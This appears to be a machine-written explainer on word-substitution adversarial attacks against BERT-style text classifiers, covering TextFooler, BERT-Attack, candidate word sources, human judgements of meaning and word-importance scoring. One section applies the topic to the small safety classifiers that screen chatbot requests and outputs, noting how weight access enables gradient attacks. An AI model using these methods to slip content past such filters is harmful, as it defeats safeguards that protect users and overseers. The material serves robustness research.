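# Word-substitution attacks on text models, and the gap between embedding-space adversaries and real words

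## Text classifiers, embeddings and the basic form of the attack

A text classifier is a program that assigns a text one of a fixed set of labels, such as spam or not spam for an email, positive or negative for a review, or harmful or harmless for a chatbot's answer. A word-substitution attack changes the label by replacing a few words of the text, ideally without changing its meaning. Researchers use these attacks to measure how reliable a classifier is, but others can use them to get text past a filter.

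The classifiers are neural networks that represent words as vectors (lists of numbers). An attacker can use calculus to quickly find a small change to these vectors that makes the classifier give a wrong answer. However, the changed vectors generally don't correspond to any words. An attacker who can submit only text has to convert them back to words, which can remove much of the effect.

### From a review to a probability

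A sentiment classifier built on BERT labels the film review "Perfect performance by the actor" positive, with 99% probability. When "spotless" replaces "perfect", the same classifier labels the review negative, with a probability that rounds to 100%. The example comes from *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), a software library for running attacks.

Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) introduced the language model BERT at Google, and most experiments on word substitution use it or a closely related model. Getting from the review to the 99% takes three steps.

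First, software splits the text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. BERT's vocabulary holds 30,000 tokens, and the software splits any word outside it into pieces. *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020) gives the example of "scrolling", which becomes "scroll" and a second piece for the ending "ing". A replacement word may therefore need more tokens than the word it replaces. The software also puts a special marker at the start of every text.

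Next, the model looks up each token's embedding in a table. The embedding is the vector that represents the token at the model's input. In the smaller of the two original BERT models, each embedding has 768 numbers, so the table holds about 23 million numbers. The model then adds two more vectors, one for the token's position and one for which of two sentences it belongs to. At this stage, "perfect" has the same token embedding in every review. "Spotless" has a different one, and the table has no entry a short way along the line between them.

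Twelve layers of computation then mix information between the positions, in both directions along the text. The vector that comes out at the position of the opening marker serves as a summary of the whole. A final layer multiplies it by a small matrix of weights and so produces one score z for each label, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

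The classifier's answer is the label with the highest probability.

### The gradient

Training a classifier means adjusting its weights to reduce a number called the loss. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct label. If that probability is 99%, the loss is about 0.01, and if it is 50%, the loss is about 0.69.

An attacker instead holds the weights fixed and measures how the loss changes with the input. The gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding of "perfect" is a list of 768 numbers, one for each number in the embedding. Each is the rate at which the loss changes when that entry increases slightly and everything else stays fixed. Together they give the direction in which the loss increases fastest. One forward and one backward pass through the network produce the gradients for every token in the text.

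With the gradient g in hand, an attacker can estimate what a swap would do without running the model on it. If the embedding changes from e to e′, the loss changes by roughly

g · (e′ − e)

where the dot means: multiply the matching entries and add up the results. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, the gradient were (0.5, −2) and the swap shifted the embedding by (0.1, −0.1). The estimate would be 0.05 + 0.2 = 0.25. This is the first-order score of the swap. It rests on two assumptions, which Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing*, spell out: the loss is close to a straight line around the original text, and all other words stay as they are. They think that in most cases probably neither holds, although searches that use the estimate usually find an adversarial example anyway.

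### What counts as an adversarial example

An adversarial example is a changed input that the model gets wrong although a person would still give it the original label. The classifier under attack is the victim model. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, whose attack TextFooler produced the "spotless" review, state the idea as two conditions on a classifier F, an original text X and a changed text X′:

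F(X′) ≠ F(X) and Sim(X′, X) ≥ ε

Sim is a function that scores how similar two texts are, from 0 to 1, and ε is the lowest score the attacker accepts. *RTD-Guard* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for detecting word-substitution attacks, still uses essentially the same definition.

Most of the difficulty is in meeting the second condition. Without it the task is trivial, since "terrible performance by the actor" also changes the label, as it should, because the meaning has changed. A common choice for Sim is the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE), a network that turns a sentence into a single vector; the similarity of two sentences is then the cosine of the angle between their vectors. Jin and colleagues also require that people still give the altered text its original label, that its meaning is preserved and that it reads naturally. A cosine score cannot establish all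 of this. Roth and colleagues note that automatic similarity scores are not yet close to human judgement. *WADBERT* (2026) describes a classifier that detects malicious web requests. One attack on it kept USE similarities of 0.92 and 0.97 on two datasets, but such scores cannot guarantee that the altered request is still valid or still malicious.

Researchers who want guarantees often replace the threshold with a list of permitted synonyms for each word. In *S-GBT* (2026), these are the word's nearest neighbours in an embedding space, and the classifier counts as robust on a text only if its answer stays correct for every combination of permitted swaps. With 50 synonyms for each of the five words in the review, there are 51⁵, or about 345 million, versions to check.

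The idea of adversarial examples came from image recognition, where changes are easier to hide. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (Zhang, Sheng and colleagues, 2019) explains that the attacker adds a perturbation η to the image x and can require that no pixel change by more than a small amount ε. Nobody will notice if a pixel's brightness goes from 120 to 121. Words have no such neighbouring values, so even the smallest swap is visible, and it may reverse the sense of the sentence. Applying the image method to embeddings anyway produces an embedding-space adversary, a perturbation of the vectors that need not correspond to any real words. *Evasion Attacks* (2026) adds that text, unlike images, is sensitive to how software splits words into tokens.

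### The four parts of an attack

Morris and colleagues divide every attack on a text model into a goal, a transformation, a set of constraints and a search method. This is useful because published attacks often differ in only one of these parts.

The goal determines whether an attack has succeeded. An untargeted attack accepts any wrong label, while a targeted attack requires a particular one. With only two labels, the two goals are the same. Search is easier if the goal is also a number that can increase gradually. The attack in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (2021) maximises 1 − P(y|x), where P(y|x) is the probability of the correct label y. For the review, 1 − P(y|x) starts at 0.01.

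For each word, the transformation generates a candidate set of words that the attack may substitute for it. These candidates come from a thesaurus, nearby embeddings or a language model's suggestions.

Constraints then rule out unsuitable candidates. Typical constraints leave function words such as "by" and "the" unchanged, require a replacement to be the same part of speech, set a minimum sentence similarity, or cap the number of changed words. They also make attacks less successful. When Jin and colleagues removed the similarity minimum from TextFooler, BERT's accuracy under attack on a set of short film reviews fell from 11.5% to 6.2%. An attack that looks stronger than another may therefore just have looser constraints.

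The remaining part of the attack is the order in which to try substitutions, because running a classifier 345 million times to attack one review is impractical. Of the 16 attacks that Morris and colleagues rebuilt in their library, half first rank the words of the text by importance, meaning how much each affects the model's output, and then replace them one by one, starting with the most important. Others use beam search, which keeps several partly changed texts at each step, or genetic algorithms, which recombine the most promising ones. The search also includes a limit on the number of trials. *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* allows 200 runs of the victim model per text when generating training data and 2,000 when testing a finished classifier.

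### What the attacker can see

An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which give the first-order score for every word in the vocabulary with little computation. An attacker with black-box access can only send in texts and look at the outputs. Jin and colleagues, and later Zhu and colleagues, assume a version in which the classifier returns its probabilities along with its label. The attacker cannot compute a gradient but can still tell whether a swap helped. For example, a fall in the probability of "positive" from 99% to 80% is progress even though the label is the same. If the classifier returns only the label, the attacker cannot see any progress until a swap changes it.

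Attacks with more access to the model should succeed more often, and the *WADBERT* results are consistent with this. Of five attacks on the web-request classifier, the one that used gradients succeeded most often on both datasets. The attacks also differed in how they picked replacement words, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of using gradients.

An attack can also combine levels of access. *Single Word Change is All You Need* (Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues, 2024) describes an insider who uses access to the model to find the most damaging words and passes the list to outsiders, who then need no access to the weights.

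### Measures and datasets

The attack success rate, one of four measures that recur in the experiments, is the share of correctly classified texts for which an attack finds a change that makes the classifier wrong. Some papers instead give the classifier's accuracy before and after the attack, from which the success rate can be calculated. In the 2020 experiments of Jin and colleagues, TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy on short film reviews from 86.0% to 11.5%. It therefore succeeded on 74.5 of every 86 reviews that BERT had classified correctly, or 87%.

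The perturbation rate is the share of words changed. It was one in five for the "spotless" review and averaged 16.7% for TextFooler on those short reviews. The query count is the number of times the attack runs the victim model, here 166 per review. It matters because a service can charge for queries, limit them or detect them. Sentence similarity, usually measured by the USE cosine, averaged 0.65. On reviews ten times as long, TextFooler changed 6.1% of the words and similarity rose to 0.86, but the attack needed 1,134 queries.

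Success rates from different papers are hard to compare. Xu and colleagues also ran TextFooler against a BERT classifier on the same collection of short reviews and report a success rate of 72.4%, while 87% follows from the original results. The gap is wider on news articles, at 65.2% against 87%. Morris and colleagues complained in 2020 that researchers often test attacks on different samples and different victim models, and they built their library partly for that reason.

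Papers on these attacks reuse the same few datasets. The training sizes below come from Devlin and colleagues for SST-2 and MNLI, and from Jin and colleagues for the rest.

| Dataset | Texts | Labels | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Sentences from film reviews | Positive, negative | 67,000 |
| MR | Film reviews of about 20 words | Positive, negative | 9,000 |
| IMDB | Film reviews of about 215 words | Positive, negative | 25,000 |
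| AG News | Titles and descriptions of news articles, about 43 words | World, sports, business, science and technology | 30,000 |
| MNLI (MultiNLI) | Pairs of sentences from speech, fiction and reports | The second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither | 392,000 |

### Classifiers in 2026

In 2026, a large language model can tell a positive film review from a negative one on request, so few people need a separate classifier for that. Classifiers now have other uses, many of them alongside language models. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes the classifiers that screen use of its model Claude Fable 5 as smaller, automated AI systems. They detect restricted biology requests and harmful outputs, and when one flags something, a less capable model takes over the request. A missed case may help someone build a weapon, and a false alarm turns away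 a student or a doctor. An update in August 2026 cut the number of biology requests that Fable 5 hands over by about 85%, mainly by flagging fewer harmless questions.

Such filters are often small because small models are faster and cheaper to run. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, estimates that a specialised model takes 10 to 70 milliseconds per decision, while a large language model takes half a second to five seconds and can cost 40 to 400 times as much. These ranges are rough and vary with hardware and text length, but measurements of particular systems fit the general pattern. Minko, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026), in *GLiNER Guard*, built filters of 145 to 209 million parameters, about the size of BERT. The fastest took 0.019 seconds per request, compared with 0.744 seconds for WildGuard, a moderation model with 7 billion parameters. Their best filter averaged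 76.9 over five safety tests on F1, a score that combines missed cases and false alarms, compared with 80.9 for WildGuard. It was worse at judging a language model's responses than at judging users' prompts, and larger models clearly outperformed it on responses.

*Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) also reports that a 395-million-parameter classifier that outputs only a label matched a guard model three times its size that writes out its reasoning first. The reasoning changed the guard's first verdict on only about 5% of inputs and required roughly 100 times as much computation. In *Do Encoders Suffice?*, Jeon, Medler and colleagues (2026) tested descendants of BERT as a cheaper substitute for language models that judge whether a chatbot's answer is harmful. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) have a large model, Claude, assess the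 safety of its own conversations, in addition to Anthropic's separate classifiers.

How vulnerable such a filter is to word substitution depends partly on who has its weights. When Fable 5 hands over a user's request, the user learns little more than that a classifier fired, which is close to label-only access. Minko and colleagues released their models publicly, so anyone can download them and compute gradients.

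## How replacement words are chosen, and whether the meaning survives

When an attack replaces "perfect" with "spotless" in a review and the classifier switches to "negative", the classifier is wrong only if the review is still positive. Whether the review stays positive depends largely on which replacement words the attack considers. Most attacks take these candidates from one of four sources: the thesaurus WordNet, the dictionary HowNet, a collection of word embeddings, or a language model's predictions. All four supply many words that change the meaning, and the automatic filters that attacks apply afterwards fail to remove many of them.

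### WordNet and HowNet

WordNet is a database of English that lists the senses of each word and the synonyms for each sense. An attack called PWWS takes its replacement words from WordNet, but it pools the synonyms of all of a word's senses. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, illustrate the problem using the review "I highly recommend it". Here "recommend" means to express a good opinion, and "commend" is a synonym in that sense. In the sense of pushing for something, its synonyms include "urge" and "advocate", so PWWS may also produce "I highly urge it".

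HowNet labels more than 100,000 English and Chinese words with about 2,000 sememes, which are basic units of meaning. The attack in *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (Zang, Qi and colleagues, 2019) uses these labels to choose replacements. One word can replace another if they are the same part of speech and a sense of one has the same sememes as a sense of the other. The attack changes only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, and puts each replacement into the right grammatical form. Zang and colleagues preferred HowNet to WordNet because WordNet has few synonyms for most words and none for many proper nouns, leaving an attack few replacements to search through. Because one matching pair of senses is enough, the problem with "recommend" can arise here too.

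### Counter-fitted embeddings

An attack can also choose replacements from a word's nearest neighbours in an embedding space. The embeddings usually come from separate tools such as GloVe, not from the victim model. These tools give each word a single vector based on the words that appear around it in a large body of text.

Word vectors learned only from context place opposites close together, because people write about, for example, expensive and inexpensive restaurants in almost the same contexts. *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha et al., 2016) lists the nearest GloVe neighbours of "expensive" as "pricey", "cheaper", "costly", "overpriced" and "inexpensive", two of which reverse the meaning.

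Their remedy, counter-fitting, adjusts finished vectors with the help of lists of known synonyms and antonyms. It measures the distance d between two words as one minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors, so d is 0 for vectors that point the same way and 1 for vectors at right angles. It then changes the vectors to make the sum of these penalties as small as possible:

- for each pair of antonyms, max(0, 1 − d)
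- for each pair of synonyms, d
- for each word and each of its original neighbours, max(0, d_new − d_old)

If "expensive" and "inexpensive" start at a distance of 0.3, they add a penalty of 0.7 to the sum. This penalty reaches zero only when their vectors are at right angles. The penalty on synonyms pulls them together. The last penalty keeps words near their old neighbours, which preserves the information in the GloVe vectors about words that are on neither list.

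Mrkšić and colleagues used 12,802 pairs of antonyms and 31,828 pairs of synonyms for a vocabulary of about 76,000 words. The procedure took less than two minutes on a laptop. Afterwards, the nearest neighbours of "expensive" were "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford". On a standard test of word similarity, the correlation between GloVe's scores and human ratings rose from 0.41 to 0.58.

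TextFooler, the attack that produced the "spotless" review, draws its candidates from a word's 50 nearest neighbours in a counter-fitted space. Counter-fitting removes most opposites from these neighbours, but each word still has only one vector, so the candidates for "recommend" are the same in a film review as in a travel warning.

### BERT-Attack

A masked language model such as BERT learned to fill in hidden words from their context, so it can propose words for a particular sentence. Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *BERT-ATTACK*, used the original BERT in this way to attack classifiers built on BERT. The attack has four steps:

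1. Rank the words of the text by how much the victim model's score for the correct label falls when a mask hides each one.
2. Run the original BERT once on the whole text, with nothing hidden, and record the K most probable tokens at each position.
3. Remove very common function words from these candidates and, for sentiment classifiers, any antonyms that appear in a dictionary.
4. Starting with the most important word, try each candidate on the victim model. Stop if the label changes. Otherwise keep the candidate that lowers the score of the correct label most, and go on to the next word.

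Li and colleagues leave a word visible when they use BERT to predict its replacements, because this keeps the predictions closer to the word's meaning. In their example, "I like the cat", "dog" would be just as good a guess as "cat" if a mask hid the word. A single run of BERT also yields candidates for every word in the text.

BERT splits rare words into several tokens, so replacing them takes an extra step. The attack combines the K candidates for each token, which gives K² combinations for a two-token word and K³ for a three-token word. Chiang and Lee list K = 48 for BERT-Attack, which gives 2,304 or 110,592 combinations. BERT ranks these by perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model, and the attack keeps the K combinations with the lowest perplexity.

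On long film reviews, BERT-Attack cut the accuracy of a BERT classifier from 90.9% to 11.4%, changing 4.4% of the words and using 454 queries per review. TextFooler left accuracy at 13.6%, changing 6.1% of the words and using 1,134 queries. In one review, BERT-Attack changed "I highly recommend it" to "I inordinately recommend it", and the label turned negative. Li and colleagues concede that some candidates are antonyms of the original word or unrelated to it. As with GloVe, this happens because words of opposite meaning fit the same contexts.

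### The candidates for one word

The table shows candidate replacements for "team" in a headline from the AG News dataset, "The Race is On: Second Private Team Sets Launch Date for Human Spaceflight". Each row except WordNet's gives the first eight of the 30 candidates that Chiang and Lee list.

| Source | Candidates for "team" |
|---|---|
| WordNet | squad |
| Counter-fitted embeddings | panels, grouping, machine, equipments, tasks, task, devices, PC |
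| BERT, word hidden | fund, label, launch, google, team, sponsor, investor, project |
| BERT, word visible | firm, one, weekend, partnership, round, team, committee, teams |

HowNet would supply every noun that has the same sememes as some sense of "team". Better words appear further down the lists. "Squad" is among the 30 from the counter-fitted embeddings, and "crew" is among the 30 that BERT predicts with the word visible. But an attack selects the candidate that misleads the classifier, which need not be the best synonym. TextFooler replaced "team" with "remit", and the full headline became "The Race is Around: Second Privy Remit Set Lanza Timeline for Hummanitarian Spaceflight".

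### How many candidates are synonyms

To see how typical this is, Chiang and Lee took the AG News articles on which TextFooler had succeeded. For every word that the attack had changed, they generated 30 candidates from each source and sorted them with the help of WordNet. These are the average numbers per set of 30:

| Source | Synonym, right sense | Synonym, wrong sense | Other form of the same word | Antonym | None of these |
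|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-fitted embeddings | 0.22 | 1.01 | 1.55 | 0 | 27.22 |
| BERT, word hidden | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 28.93 |
| BERT, word visible | 0.14 | 0.58 | 1.19 | 0.09 | 27.99 |

Chiang and Lee group BERT-Attack with the methods that hide the word being replaced, but Li and colleagues describe leaving it visible. The last row therefore applies to BERT-Attack.

WordNet does better, but by less than one would expect of a thesaurus. Of the 26,600 replacements PWWS made in its successful attacks on the same dataset, about three quarters were synonyms for the wrong sense of the word, such as "around the cosmos" for "around the world". Synonyms for the right sense made up 20.2% according to the paper's main text and 16.2% according to its appendix.

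This test is strict. It relies on WordNet's lists and on software that guesses which sense the writer meant, and nobody rated the words in the last column. Some of them must be usable, because a good replacement need not be a dictionary synonym. For example, BERT-Attack changed "story" to "plot" in a film review, which did no harm. The test can also accept a bad replacement, as in "I highly commend it", which sounds wrong. But judging by the candidates for "team", most of the words in the last column do seem unsuitable.

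### What the filters miss

Attacks don't use these lists unfiltered, with the exception of PWWS. Five kinds of filter are common:

- **Part of speech.** The replacement must be the same part of speech as the original, although TextFooler lets nouns and verbs replace each other.
- **Word similarity.** The cosine between the two counter-fitted vectors must reach a minimum, which is 0.5 in TextFooler.
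- **Sentence similarity.** An encoder such as the Universal Sentence Encoder compares the text before and after the swap, often only in a window of seven words on either side.
- **Perplexity.** A language model such as GPT-2 checks that the swap doesn't make the text much less probable.
- **Grammar.** A checker such as LanguageTool, a free program with thousands of hand-written rules, looks for new errors.

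Chiang and Lee measured how well word similarity separates synonyms in the right sense from three other kinds of words, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The score was 0.98 for antonyms, which is what counter-fitting is meant to achieve, but only 0.63 for synonyms in the wrong sense. For other forms of the same word it was 0.43, worse than guessing, because forms such as "recommends" often lie closer to "recommend" than synonyms such as "commend" do. Raising the minimum similarity therefore favours swaps that break the grammar over swaps that keep the meaning.

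Sentence similarity is even less useful. Chiang and Lee replaced between one and ten words per article, using one type of replacement at a time. The similarity score fell about as much with synonyms as with antonyms. Even with random common words, it stayed roughly above 0.80, and attacks often set the minimum allowed score at about 0.85 or lower. The encoder gives similar vectors to any two texts that share most of their words. Chiang and Lee also tried four other encoders. Two had similar trouble distinguishing good swaps from bad ones. The other two, which had extra training on a sentence-similarity dataset, did better with antonyms, though at least one still confused word senses.

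The grammar check started with 1,039 texts in which LanguageTool had found no errors. An average of 4.37 verbs per text were then changed to the wrong form. LanguageTool found 0.97 errors per text in the altered versions, and none in a passage that begins "IBM to hires even more new workers".

### What human judges found

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), who built the TextAttack library, asked people whether adversarial word substitutions preserved meaning in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*. They ran TextFooler against BERT, and a genetic-algorithm attack against an older kind of network, then took 100 successful examples for each pairing of attack and dataset. Ten Mechanical Turk crowdworkers judged each example. They saw the original and altered passages side by side in random order, with the differences highlighted, and rated the statement that the changes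 "preserve the original meaning" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

The wording of the question affects how people judge whether a substitution preserves meaning. Earlier studies often asked whether the two sentences were similar. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* points out in its appendix that people tend to say yes if the sentences share many words, even when the meanings differ.

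Morris and colleagues asked people whether they agreed that the substitutions preserved a text's meaning, and wanted an average rating of at least 4 ("agree"). TextFooler scored 3.28 and the genetic attack 2.70. In one example, TextFooler changed a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

They also found that 38% of the changes introduced grammatical errors. This figure comes from LanguageTool, not from the workers, and is probably too low because the program misses many errors. In a later and larger study, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023), people reported new errors in 40.6% of changed texts, while LanguageTool found errors in only 17.7%.

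Morris and colleagues then ran further surveys to find how strict the filters would have to be for people to agree that the meaning survives. They settled on a minimum word similarity of 0.9 and a minimum sentence similarity of 0.98. They added these limits and a grammar check to TextFooler and attacked BERT classifiers again. The datasets included Yelp, which holds reviews of businesses, and SNLI, which holds sentence pairs like those in MNLI.

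| Dataset | Meaning preserved (1–5), before | After | Attack success rate, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI | not rated | not rated | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI | not rated | not rated | 95.1% | 14.8% |

The limit on word similarity caused most of the drop in the attack's success rate. Removing it raised success on MR back to 52.9%, compared with 28.7% without the limit on sentence similarity and 11.6% without the grammar check. Even in the stricter attack's output, Chiang and Lee found mostly wrong word forms, such as "recall voted" for "recall vote" and "world oil marketed" for "world oil market". These errors are to be expected when the similarity limit favours other forms of the same word and the grammar checker misses the wrong ones.

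### Which attacks keep the label

A positive film review can lose much of its sense and still be an adversarial example, as long as it remains plainly positive and fools the classifier. To measure how often people still see the original label, Dyrmishi and colleagues showed 378 participants texts of up to 50 words from three sets of reviews, some unaltered and some changed by one of nine attacks, and asked whether each was positive or negative. Participants gave 88.8% of the unaltered texts the label in the dataset, but only 71.9% of the changed ones. For the two attacks not in the table, the figure was about 87%.

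| Attack | Source of candidates | Texts given the original label |
|---|---|---|
| BAE | Masked language model | 55.4% |
| CLARE | Masked language model | 55.4% |
| PSO (Zang and colleagues) | HowNet | 63.5% |
| BERT-Attack | Masked language model | 71.1% |
| PWWS | WordNet | 74.8% |
| Fast genetic attack | Counter-fitted embeddings | 84.2% |
| TextFooler | Counter-fitted embeddings | 85.9% |

With two possible labels, 55% is close to random guessing. Counter-fitted embeddings do best, even though few of the words they supply are dictionary synonyms. Chiang and Lee found that fewer than 1% of TextFooler's swaps on news articles were synonyms in the right sense, far below the share for PWWS. Counter-fitting probably does well because a sentiment label depends mostly on not confusing good with bad, which counter-fitting helps with. The attacks also differ in their filters, so the table doesn't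 isolate the effect of the source of replacement words.

People also judged 60% of the changed texts to be computer-altered, compared with 21% of the unaltered ones. The number of changed words had no measurable effect on whether a text kept its original label, so a low perturbation rate does not guarantee a valid example.

The papers that introduced these attacks had usually reported better ratings, from far fewer people. BERT-Attack used three annotators. For 100 film reviews, their majority verdict matched the original label 91% of the time before the attack and 85% after it. For sentence pairs from MNLI, the match rate fell from 90% to 70%.

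### Human studies from 2025 and 2026

Recent results are mixed, and the worst come from a word-level attack. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (Fazla, Krauter and colleagues, 2025) describes the attack, which takes candidate words from RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, and can also delete words. On a fact-checking dataset, it changed the answer of a hardened RoBERTa classifier every time, with an average automatic similarity score of 0.84 out of 1. Human raters in a 2024 competition judged a sample, nearly all of it from that same test, and found that 7% of the texts kept their meaning, 63% changed it and 30% were nonsense. Fazla and colleagues attribute the changed meanings to the language model, whose suggestions fit the context whether or not they mean the same as the original words. They suspect that deletions produced much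 of the nonsense.

Studies of other kinds of attack report better ratings. *Beyond Global Scalars* (2026) tests detectors of AI-written text against 36 kinds of alteration. Three annotators checked 300 pairs and found at least 92% of the altered texts fluent and faithful to the topic, though staying on topic is easier than keeping the meaning. In *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks* (2025), 244 participants judged how realistic false statements were, given a summary of each. Rewritten versions averaged 3.83 and 3.85, not significantly different from 3.89 for the originals. Rewriting may have an advantage over word substitution because it can adapt the rest of a sentence to a new word.

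Many researchers still rely on automatic scores to judge whether meaning survives. *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025), which attacks language models that review scientific papers, says most of its changes preserve meaning. Its evidence for TextFooler and BERT-Attack is a score above 0.98 on BERTScore, an automatic measure of similarity. *destroR* (2025), a set of attacks on Bangla text, also uses an automatic score but says a human study is still needed.

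### Attacks within a stricter space

One reply to these criticisms is to fix the permitted changes and have people check that they are safe before an attack searches among them. Ivgi and Berant (2021) did this in *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training*, after finding that TextFooler's rules allowed "unconvincing" to replace "compelling". They started from a smaller synonym dictionary and rejected any swap that changed the part of speech, raised perplexity under GPT-2 by more than 25% or lowered sentence similarity too far. An attack could change at most 10% of the words.

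They then asked 25 graduate students in language technology to label 250 original texts and two changed versions of each, one with random permitted swaps and one produced by their attack. Two students labelled each version, and no student saw more than one version of the same text. BoolQ, the third dataset, contains yes-or-no questions about passages from Wikipedia.

| Dataset | Human accuracy, original | Random swaps | Attack |
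|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 98.0% | 98.0% | 96.0% |
| SST-2 | 97.0% | 96.0% | 94.4% |
| BoolQ | 89.0% | 91.5% | 83.5% |

The labels of film reviews hardly changed. The BoolQ result is less convincing, with a fall of 5.5 points, perhaps because changing a single word can remove the fact needed to answer a question.

Attacks still worked within these limits, at least on long texts. Ivgi and Berant ran two attacks on each text, with up to 2,000 queries each, and counted the classifier as robust on that text only if both failed. BERT's accuracy fell from 93.4% to 41.2% on IMDB, an attack success rate of 56%. On the short sentences of SST-2, it fell only from 91.9% to 80.5%, a success rate of 12%. An average SST-2 sentence has about 28 permitted versions, while an IMDB review has about 10⁶⁴.

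The low success rates reported by Morris and colleagues don't show that BERT is safe from valid swaps. On IMDB, they found a success rate of 14%, while Ivgi and Berant found 56%. The two studies used different filters and standards. Morris and colleagues required people to agree that the meaning survived, while Ivgi and Berant required people to agree that the label did. Ivgi and Berant also searched more thoroughly, using a method that can return to an earlier version of the text when a series of swaps fails.

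### What a success rate counts

An attack counts as a success whenever it changes the classifier's answer, because the true label of the new text is unknown. Zang and colleagues give the example of a model that identifies the gender of the person in a sentence. If an attack changes "she" to "he" and the model changes its answer, the attack counts as a success even though the model is right to change it.

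The human studies can be used to roughly correct an attack's success rate. If an attack changes the classifier's answer on 90 of 100 texts, and people give 71.9% of those texts their original label, the average in the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, then about 65 of the 100 are adversarial examples in the proper sense. This estimate is slightly too low, because people also disagreed with the dataset's labels on about 11% of the unaltered texts. Adjusting for this raises it to about 73. For the weakest attacks in the study, the same calculation gives between 50 and 56.

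Even the corrected number may undercount the vulnerable texts. An attack stops at the first change that works, and if that change is invalid, a longer search might have found a valid one. Strict filters also contribute to the undercount because they reject some good swaps along with the bad.

How much of the original must survive also depends on the attacker's goal. Morris and colleagues mention people who share pirated documents, whose readers know that someone has altered the text and don't mind as long as they can still understand it. Clumsy grammar would not stop such an attack, but it could make the reader of a phishing email suspicious.

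## Ranking the words of a single text by importance

Many attacks use an importance score for each word to determine which to replace first. A word's score is specific to one text, since "great" may determine the label of one review and hardly affect the label of another.

### Importance scores

The most direct way to score a word is to delete it and see how far the probability of the correct label falls. If F_Y(X) is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label Y of a text X, and X∖wᵢ is the text without its i-th word, the score is

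I(wᵢ) = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X∖wᵢ)

Jin and colleagues use this score in TextFooler. If deleting the word changes the label, they add the rise in the new label's probability. For example, if deleting "perfect" took a review from 99% to 30% positive, the probability of "positive" would fall by 0.69 and that of "negative" would rise by 0.69, for a score of 1.38.

Other attacks replace the word with a placeholder. *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018) uses the "unknown" entry that older networks keep for words outside their dictionary. A black-box attacker has no access to the gradient, but can make this same change to each word in turn and measure the response. BeamAttack, by Fazla and colleagues, uses BERT's mask token and measures the drop in the raw score z instead of the probability. This helps when the classifier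 is almost certain, because the raw score can then fall a lot while the probability barely changes.

All of these scores cost one query per word. An attacker with the model's weights can instead score every word at once by the size of the gradient of the loss L:

I(wᵢ) = Σⱼ ‖∇L(eⱼ)‖

Here the sum runs over the tokens j that make up the word, ∇L(eⱼ) is the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding of token j, and the bars denote vector length. Some researchers average over the tokens instead, because the sum gives higher scores to rare words that are split into many tokens. The length of the gradient measures how fast the loss rises in the steepest direction, but there may be no usable word in that direction. For example, a gradient of (0.5, −2) has length 2.06 regardless of which replacement words are available.

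Attention gives a fourth kind of score. In each layer, BERT computes weights that determine how much information each position takes from every other position. Attention rollout combines these weights across all L layers:

Â⁽ˡ⁾ = normalise(½A⁽ˡ⁾ + ½I), R = Â⁽¹⁾ × … × Â⁽ᴸ⁾

A⁽ˡ⁾ is the table of attention weights in layer l, and I is the identity matrix, which accounts for the information each position carries over from the layer below. A token's score is the sum of its column in R. The calculation doesn't use the label, so a word can score highly without affecting the classifier's answer. The variant Grad-SAM multiplies the attention weights by their gradients, which makes the scores depend on the label.

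### TextFooler step by step

TextFooler is the standard example of an attack that ranks first and replaces afterwards. It works as follows:

1. Delete each word in turn, compute its importance and sort the words. Drop function words such as "the" and "when".
2. Take the most important remaining word and collect its 50 nearest neighbours in the counter-fitted embedding space. Discard those whose cosine similarity is too low, and those that are a different part of speech.
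3. Put each remaining candidate into the text. Discard it if sentence similarity falls below the minimum, and otherwise run the victim model on the result.
4. If any candidates change the label, choose the one that keeps sentence similarity highest, and stop.
5. If none does, keep the candidate that lowers the probability of the correct label most, and return to step 2 with the next word. The attack fails if it runs out of words.

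The original paper gives 0.7 as the minimum similarity in step 2, but later users often ran the attack with 0.5. In step 1, the attack ranks the words once, on the original text, and does not update the ranking after a swap. Ranking uses a small share of the queries, about 20 of 166 on 20-word film reviews, and the rest go to trying out candidates.

TextFooler's results on film reviews were typical of what Jin and colleagues found in 2020. These are their results for BERT on other kinds of text, with 1,000 examples per dataset:

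| Dataset | Average words | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 8 | 89.4% | 4.0% | 18.5% | 60 |
| MNLI | 11 | 85.1% | 9.6% | 15.2% | 78 |
| AG News | 43 | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
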